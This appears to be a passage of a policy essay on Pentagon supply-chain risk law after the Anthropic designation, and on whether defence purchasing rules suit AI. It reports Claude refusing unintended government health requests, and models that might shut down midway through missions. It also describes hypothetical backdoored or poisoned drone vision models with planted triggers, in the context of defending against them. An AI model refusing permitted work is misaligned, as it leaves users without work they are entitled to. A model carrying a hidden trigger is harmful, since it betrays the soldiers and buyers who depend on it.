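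The best textual argument against her reading is that Congress wrote "any person" instead of "adversary", the word used in the older statute. That change clearly widens the range of people who can pose a risk. It is weaker evidence of what they must do to pose one, because a law can cover any person and still require sabotage. The provision for delayed notice also fits her reading somewhat better, since warning a secret saboteur gives him time to hide the evidence, while a company that has published its terms has nothing to hide.

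### Three suppliers under three readings

A subcontractor that supplies the strike drone's vision model could cause trouble in several ways. None of the judges discussed these examples, so the table's answers are inferences from their reasoning. The table has two rows for carelessness because a firm can be careless about quality or security.

| What the subcontractor does | Lin, Section 3252 | Katsas, Section 4713 | Henderson, Section 4713 |
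|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly trains the model to ignore trucks with a mark on the roof | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Openly trains it to refuse any target inside a town | Not covered | Covered, if the Pentagon reasonably finds a danger to national security | Not covered |
| Never tests it on snow | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Protects its update server so badly that an enemy could get in | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |

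The Pentagon will seldom have proof that a supplier is a saboteur, because a good saboteur leaves little evidence. Lin asked for an "articulable basis" for suspicion. If courts required much more than that, the statute would be useless against saboteurs, its most obvious targets. Lin would presumably accept evidence of a payment from a foreign intelligence service or an unexplained change to the training data, but the government had no such evidence about Anthropic.

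The readings clearly differ on only one of the four, the open refuser. Even under Katsas's reading, the result might change if the limit were written into the licence but not built into the model. The majority stressed the restrictions that Anthropic builds into its model, and a model that can still attack targets in towns, in breach of its licence, does not deprive the army of that capability. But the majority also counted uncertainty about what a contract allowed, so a supplier could not safely rely on this distinction.

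Even the broadest reading probably doesn't cover the firm that forgot about snow, because nobody there skilfully arranged or controlled anything. So honest error would fall outside both statutes.

The firm with the weak server is different because both statutes cover the risk that anyone, not only the supplier, may interfere with a system. SolarWinds meant its customers no harm, yet intruders sent a backdoor through its updates. Lin wrote as though the excluded company itself had to be the adversary, but she wasn't deciding a case of this kind, and the text of Section 3252 doesn't require it. A supplier that isn't hostile can therefore probably be a supply-chain risk if it exposes the buyer to an adversary.

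### Ordinary licence terms and missions that fail midway

Contractors reacted before any court had ruled. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. One partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to weapons. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

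Government lawyers then said the Section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors could use Claude for other customers, and could use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Hegseth had announced a much broader restriction, and a contractor who cut ties in February because of his announcement would have had no legal reason to do so.

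Since September the larger worry has been about ordinary licence terms, which CCIA thinks the ruling confuses with hostile acts. Suppose a company sells the army mapping software for 500 users, and the program locks out the 501st. The company has arranged its product to decline access, which fits the dictionary definitions of "manipulate" and "deny" that the majority used. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. Few secretaries would exclude a company over a seat limit. But the threat could help the Pentagon negotiate a lower price, and judges who defer heavily on national security won't often overturn the Pentagon's findings.

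Anthropic makes the same complaint more strongly in its petition, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Some checks remain, since the secretary must still make the required findings and contractors can still sue. But a company can't protect itself just by being honest about its terms, and it may decide to keep its best products away from the Pentagon.

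The government worries about missions failing midway. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters. A soldier whose planning software stops during an attack is in the same danger whether its maker was malicious or scrupulous, which is the best reason for ignoring motive. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao also suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with lost trust in the vendor, might be enough to justify the label, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

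This is a convincing reason not to use a model in an operation, and Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. It is a weaker reason to treat a supplier that openly refuses some uses like a saboteur. A commander can plan around a limit or buy something else if he knows about it, but he can't do that with a hidden function. However, only some of a language model's refusals are disclosed in advance. Anthropic announced two forbidden uses, but Claude also turned down requests from government health officials that nobody had meant to forbid.

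Any company's language model can refuse requests unintentionally, and excluding one supplier doesn't prevent such refusals in the models that replace it. The Pentagon could address them more directly by recording what each model refuses during testing before use. For limits that a supplier insists on, Congress could create a separate power to exclude a product from subcontracts, with advance notice and without calling its maker a threat to national security. Lin's worry about retaliation would remain, because a secretary could abuse that power too, but the abuse would do less harm to an innocent company.

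## Do defence purchasing rules work for software and AI?

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic by statute, a step it rarely takes. For nearly every other supplier, it relies on ordinary purchasing rules, which determine who may bid, what bidders must disclose and which tests a product must pass. Most of these rules date from a time when armed forces mainly bought hardware.

### How an army buys a fuze

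The purchase of a mechanical artillery fuze shows what the older rules assume. The army approves a drawing, and the maker needs permission to depart from it. One prime contractor signs the contract, answers for its subcontractors and passes many of the government's terms down to them. Inspectors can visit the factory, and workers who handle secrets need security clearances. Testers fire a sample from each batch, and the army rejects the batch if too many fuzes fail.

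These checks depend on one another. The army can judge the rest of the batch from a sample only because the factory made every fuze to the same drawing. The result also stays valid for years, because a stored fuze may corrode but doesn't receive updates.

### From trusted factories to measured assurance

The Pentagon applied the same thinking to chips. In 2004, under what became the Trusted Foundry programme, it signed a ten-year contract that gave military designers access to IBM's chip factories in the United States. A Pentagon laboratory later accredited other trusted suppliers, including firms that design, package and test chips.

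Instruction 5200.44, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and reissued in 2024, applies to national security systems and other systems critical to a mission. It requires programme managers to identify the most important components and to use intelligence about the companies that make them. The 2012 version also required chips custom-made for military use to come from an accredited supplier. That requirement did not cover ordinary commercial chips, so an Nvidia module in a strike drone would not have needed to come from an accredited supplier.

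The programme's weakness was that military orders make up only about 1% of the chip market. In 2015 IBM handed its factories to GlobalFoundries, a company then owned by Abu Dhabi, and the Pentagon could do little about it. The most advanced factories were by then mostly in Taiwan and South Korea.

From about 2020, Pentagon officials therefore promoted an approach they call "quantifiable assurance". A commercial factory may make the chip, and the buyer uses design checks, production records and tests on finished chips to decide how much to trust the chip. This approach has only partly replaced accreditation. It also relies partly on inspection, and nobody has publicly shown that inspection can find a trojan in the newest chips.

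### A certificate for the contractor's computers

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, extends supplier vetting to computer networks. The Pentagon announced it in 2019, redesigned it, and began writing it into contracts on 10 November 2025. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements. Level 2, for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified information, has 110, and Level 3 adds more for the most sensitive programmes. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that CMMC would eventually cover more than 200,000 companies, and that about 77,000 of them would need a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt.

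Outside cybersecurity assessments were due to become mandatory for many defence contractors on 10 November 2026. In July the Pentagon suspended this requirement because its research suggested that many companies would leave the defence business, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). The underlying security requirements still apply. The Pentagon can also still require companies to assess themselves (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026).

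There were also too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, put the number at around 100 and quoted experts who thought thousands were needed. A certificate lasts three years, so 100 assessors would each have had to certify about 257 companies a year, or roughly one every working day.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in September that more than half of some 1,100 responses from contractors supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is unsurprising, since contractors would have paid for the assessments. Her stronger point is that the scheme should rely less on one-time checks, because a company's network will have changed by the following month. A task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in October, according to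 Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Even a fully enforced CMMC would leave a large gap, because it covers how a company protects information on its own computers, not what it delivers. Meeting the requirements would make the drone's vision model harder for an intruder to reach at the supplier's office. But a company could meet all 110 of them and still deliver a model trained on poisoned pictures.

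### Where software stops resembling a fuze

An acceptance test covers one version of a product, and the supplier may replace that version within weeks. Britain found it hard to keep up with such changes in telecoms equipment. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearances examined the source code of its network equipment. In 2019 the centre's oversight board, led by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. One reason was that Huawei's way of building software made it hard to confirm that the code in Banbury matched the code running in British networks. Few defence buyers get nearly as much access to a supplier's code.

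AI also weakens the idea that a prime contractor can answer for everyone below it. A prime contractor can write terms into a subcontract with a labelling company, but it has no contract with a stranger whose picture of a truck, posted online years earlier, was in the training data of the public model the contractor started from. The contractor may never learn that the picture was used.

Commercial suppliers have little reason to accept military terms. A company that sells computing modules to millions of civilians is unlikely to freeze a design or open its factory to inspectors for an order of a few thousand units. The Pentagon can pay for a special version, but then it loses much of the low price and quick delivery that made the commercial product attractive.

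### An invented targeting programme

The Pentagon has had a separate purchasing route for software, the Software Acquisition Pathway, since 2020. Programmes on this pathway plan in outline rather than fixing every requirement at the start, then release software in short cycles with continuous testing. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examined whether the pathway's guidance also works for AI.

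They took two hypothetical programmes through the pathway's planning phase and looked for guidance on five concerns. One programme combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and runs on computers near the front. The other, included for comparison, is a conventional programme that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing useful. The table shows the ratings for the targeting programme.

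| Concern | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rights to it | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where data came from or how well people labelled it |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents that a programme office may overlook |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, weights and software |
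| Support after delivery | Partial | No fixed point at which falling performance triggers retraining or a new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required check that operators can override the system |

The guidance was generally good enough for the flight planner, which suggests the gaps come from AI rather than from a badly written pathway. Of these gaps, the missing record of releases matters most for supply-chain trust. If the targeting program began to choose the wrong vehicles, its managers might be unable to tell whether the cause was an intrusion, poisoned data, altered weights or a faulty third-party component. They might also be unable to return to a version they knew was sound.

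The ratings are one person's judgement, because only one of the two researchers had bought systems for the armed forces. They cover written guidance, and a programme office may do better or worse than its instructions. The "partial" rating for support after delivery may be generous, because it relies heavily on a White House budget office memorandum that exempts national security systems, which would almost certainly include a real targeting programme.

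Lugo and Davis recommend an AI branch of the pathway, in which every programme would have to record where its data came from and the conditions for retraining, rollback and renewed approval. This would cost little compared with the programme itself, but it would help only if the supplier agreed to hand over the information.

### Who may open and retrain the model

Under American defence purchasing rules, the government usually gets broad rights to software it paid to develop and narrower rights to software a company developed with its own money. For commercial software, it normally accepts the seller's usual licence. Most large AI models are commercial software, so the government may have no right to see their weights or training data.

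The Pentagon has had this trouble with hardware. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes a 2006 report in which the Government Accountability Office found that the Army and Air Force lacked rights to technical data for several systems, including the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 fighter. The Air Force wanted to be able to maintain the C-17 at its own depots, but some subcontractors refused to supply the data. The auditors advised the Pentagon to secure such rights early, when it had the most bargaining power.

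In August 2025 the Pentagon published guidance advising programmes that expect to retrain an AI model to plan how they will obtain rights to its training data, weights and documentation. Trope counts nine references to retraining in the 15-page guidance, but finds that it does not specify who will do it. The developer, the Pentagon or one of the developer's competitors could retrain the model, but the developer may refuse to license the Pentagon or a competitor to do so.

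Retraining can also change what a model is for. In Trope's example, someone could adapt a model built for aerial reconnaissance to pick targets for an armed drone. An army may have good reason to want to retrain a model, since a new enemy vehicle can appear at any time, but a developer that has forbidden uses such as targeting also has good reason to keep the weights to itself. Trope expects some companies to decline to bid.

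Access is hardest to get when the Pentagon buys a service, because the model stays on somebody else's computers. It is also uncertain under "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible contracts exempt from most of the standard purchasing clauses. Spending on these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to *The Business of Military AI* (2026) by Amos Toh and Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The agreements attract companies that dislike government paperwork, partly because they let companies keep more of their intellectual property.

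The Pentagon has had poor results when it has relied on suppliers to describe their own models. In 2021 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked vendors to fill in worksheets about how they prevented model tampering, among other things. A review the next year found that vendors often left out basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check.

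The contract for the strike drone should therefore give the army the model's weights, a record of the training data and permission to retrain the model. The army could then check for tampering itself and, if the model fails on snow, correct it without waiting for the supplier.

### The Army's command prototype

In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril a $100 million contract for a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies were partners. Anduril had a version working in a field test eight weeks after the award.

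In a memorandum of 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, rated the platform "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system did not log what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws awaiting assessment. "We cannot verify that the software itself is secure," Chiulli wrote. According to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, he also described what looked like "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

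Anduril replied that the memorandum was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found flaws in its own platform. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, said the memorandum was part of a process for sorting and fixing weaknesses. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December Congress was considering a bill to withhold half of the system's development money until Congress had proof that it worked.

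By the summer of 2026 more than 60 companies were contributing to the platform. Joe Welch, the official in charge, said that every application now went through code scans and a technical review before soldiers used it. In one test, monitoring software detected an application behaving oddly and isolated it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). In late July the Army declared the platform ready for more units, although the general whose division had tested it called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

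Both sides of the argument over speed can use this case. A reformer can point out that an internal reviewer found the faults in a prototype, within about two months of the award, when a traditional programme might still have been writing its requirements. The Army also seems not to have punished the reviewer, Chiulli, whom its staff page later listed as acting chief information officer. A critic can answer that controlling who sees secret data is basic and should have been built in from the start. Most of the evidence that the Army has fixed the faults comes from its own officials, who have an interest in the programme's success.

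### Engineers in China on Pentagon cloud systems

The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive cloud data to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed how Microsoft had worked around this rule for nearly a decade. When a system needed repair, an engineer, sometimes in China, met an American "digital escort" in a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort, who had a security clearance, copied them into the Pentagon's system.

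The escorts often couldn't understand what they were pasting. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour and up, and required a clearance but not programming skill. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one of them said. The systems held unclassified data, but some of it directly supported military operations.

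Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data, that escorts received training and that it also reviewed requests internally to catch unsafe ones. A former executive who had helped design the scheme said that problems would show up in the logs. Microsoft also said it had told the government about the arrangement. But the security plan it gave the Pentagon in 2025 did not mention engineers in China or other foreign engineers, according to a copy obtained by ProPublica.

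Nobody has shown that an engineer used this access for an attack. The vetting still clearly failed, because the Pentagon had checked the person typing the commands but not the engineer who understood them. Federal guidance for maintenance inside government offices already said that escorts should be technically qualified. The manager who negotiated with officials said Microsoft had rejected hiring Americans to do the work because it would be too expensive.

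Defense Secretary Hegseth ended the use of Chinese engineers, sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit and a separate investigation, according to the Department of War. In September 2025 the Pentagon banned suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. A law signed that December extended the ban to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's questions about the status of the audit and the investigation.

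These measures address the engineers' location more than the escorts' lack of skill. The Pentagon told ProPublica in August 2025 that it might still let engineers from other foreign countries work through escorts. An engineer in a friendly country is less exposed to orders from Beijing, but an escort who can't read code won't notice if a criminal has bribed that engineer.

### The case for buying faster

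Reformers argue that slow purchasing has victims too, although they don't appear in any test report. In February 2005 Marines in Iraq urgently asked for more than 1,000 vehicles built to withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon began buying such vehicles in large numbers only in 2007, and until then soldiers and Marines kept dying in vehicles with flat, thinly armoured floors. The Pentagon's inspector general later criticised the delay.

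For small drones, a long review may defeat its own purpose. Suppose a review takes a year and enemy jamming makes each version of a drone obsolete in three months. By the time the army approves a version, that version and the next three will be obsolete. Soldiers will then either fight without drones or buy unreviewed ones themselves. The army also has less to lose from a bad model when drones are cheap, because it can discard the model after a few flights, which it could not do with a fighter jet.

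Hegseth has rebuilt the purchasing system around this argument. In March 2025 he made the software pathway and two flexible kinds of contract, including the "other transaction", the default for buying software. In July he told the armed forces to treat small drones as consumable supplies and let lower-ranking commanders buy them. In November he began an overhaul meant to put purchasing on a "wartime footing", with a mandate "to accept more risk". Army Secretary Dan Driscoll gave the reasoning in July 2026, saying the biggest danger to national defence was "not moving fast enough".

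### The case for testing

Toh and Ayoub think the reformers are cutting the wrong things. Hegseth halved the staff and ended the contractor support of the office that oversees operational testing, which was responsible for 268 weapon systems. Some industry leaders also want experienced suppliers to certify their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare this proposal with the freedom that American regulators gave Boeing before two of its airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

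Their best evidence is how badly some military AI has performed outside the conditions it was built for. Target-recognition software developed under Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for analysing drone and satellite pictures, correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% of the time in snow, according to a 2024 Bloomberg report. Soldiers were right 84% of the time. In a 2021 Air Force test, another system detected missile threats only 25% of the time because the pictures were taken from a different angle than its training images. Image models have improved since then, but only a new test can show whether a particular one now works in snow.

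Skipping tests doesn't always save time, either. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The next year, auditors found that officials had not set basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headsets. The programme had cost about $1.5 billion by 2023, when a congressman revealed that most soldiers who tried the headset reported at least one physical impairment. By early 2026 the Army still had no effective prototype. Earlier testing with a few dozen soldiers might have exposed the problem for far less money.

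Reformers complain mostly about paperwork, fixed requirements and waiting for approval, while the Brennan Center's examples concern trials of the product itself. An army could cut those delays and keep the trials. It could hold its own secret collection of 10,000 labelled pictures, including some of snow, smoke and ambulances, and test every new version of the drone's vision model on them before loading it. At 50 pictures a second, each test would take less than four minutes, though collecting and labelling the pictures would take much longer.

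Such a test would probably miss a planted trigger, so the army still needs the weights and the training data, and it has to ask for them before it signs the contract. A buyer who skips that negotiation to save a month may be unable to get the weights and data later at a reasonable price. Fast purchasing is therefore easier to defend for a flight controller that the army can replace next month than for a contract that ties it to one company's model for years.

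### New security rules and outside audits

Congress has begun to write rules for AI itself. The defence authorisation act for 2026 told the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for all its AI (Section 1512) and to write a security framework for its AI suppliers (Section 1513). The framework must address data poisoning, tampering, insider threats and model theft, which CMMC was not designed to cover. But Congress wanted the Pentagon to build the framework on existing schemes such as CMMC, and about seven months later the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments. If suppliers only assess themselves, the new framework could end up like the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets.

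In 2025, Congress also began requiring a report whenever the Pentagon waives its directive on autonomous weapons, naming the weapon and giving the reason. The reports let the defence committees see whether urgent need has become a routine excuse, though the requirement doesn't limit the waivers.

Auditors hired by AI companies may also provide outside checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. These commitments are not purchasing rules, and they don't cover the small firm that trains a drone's vision model. But for the large language models that military planners use, an auditor inside the company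 could examine training data and weights that the Pentagon has no contractual right to see. How useful this is to a military buyer will depend on whether the auditors look for tampering and whether the Pentagon gets their findings. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditor deadline.
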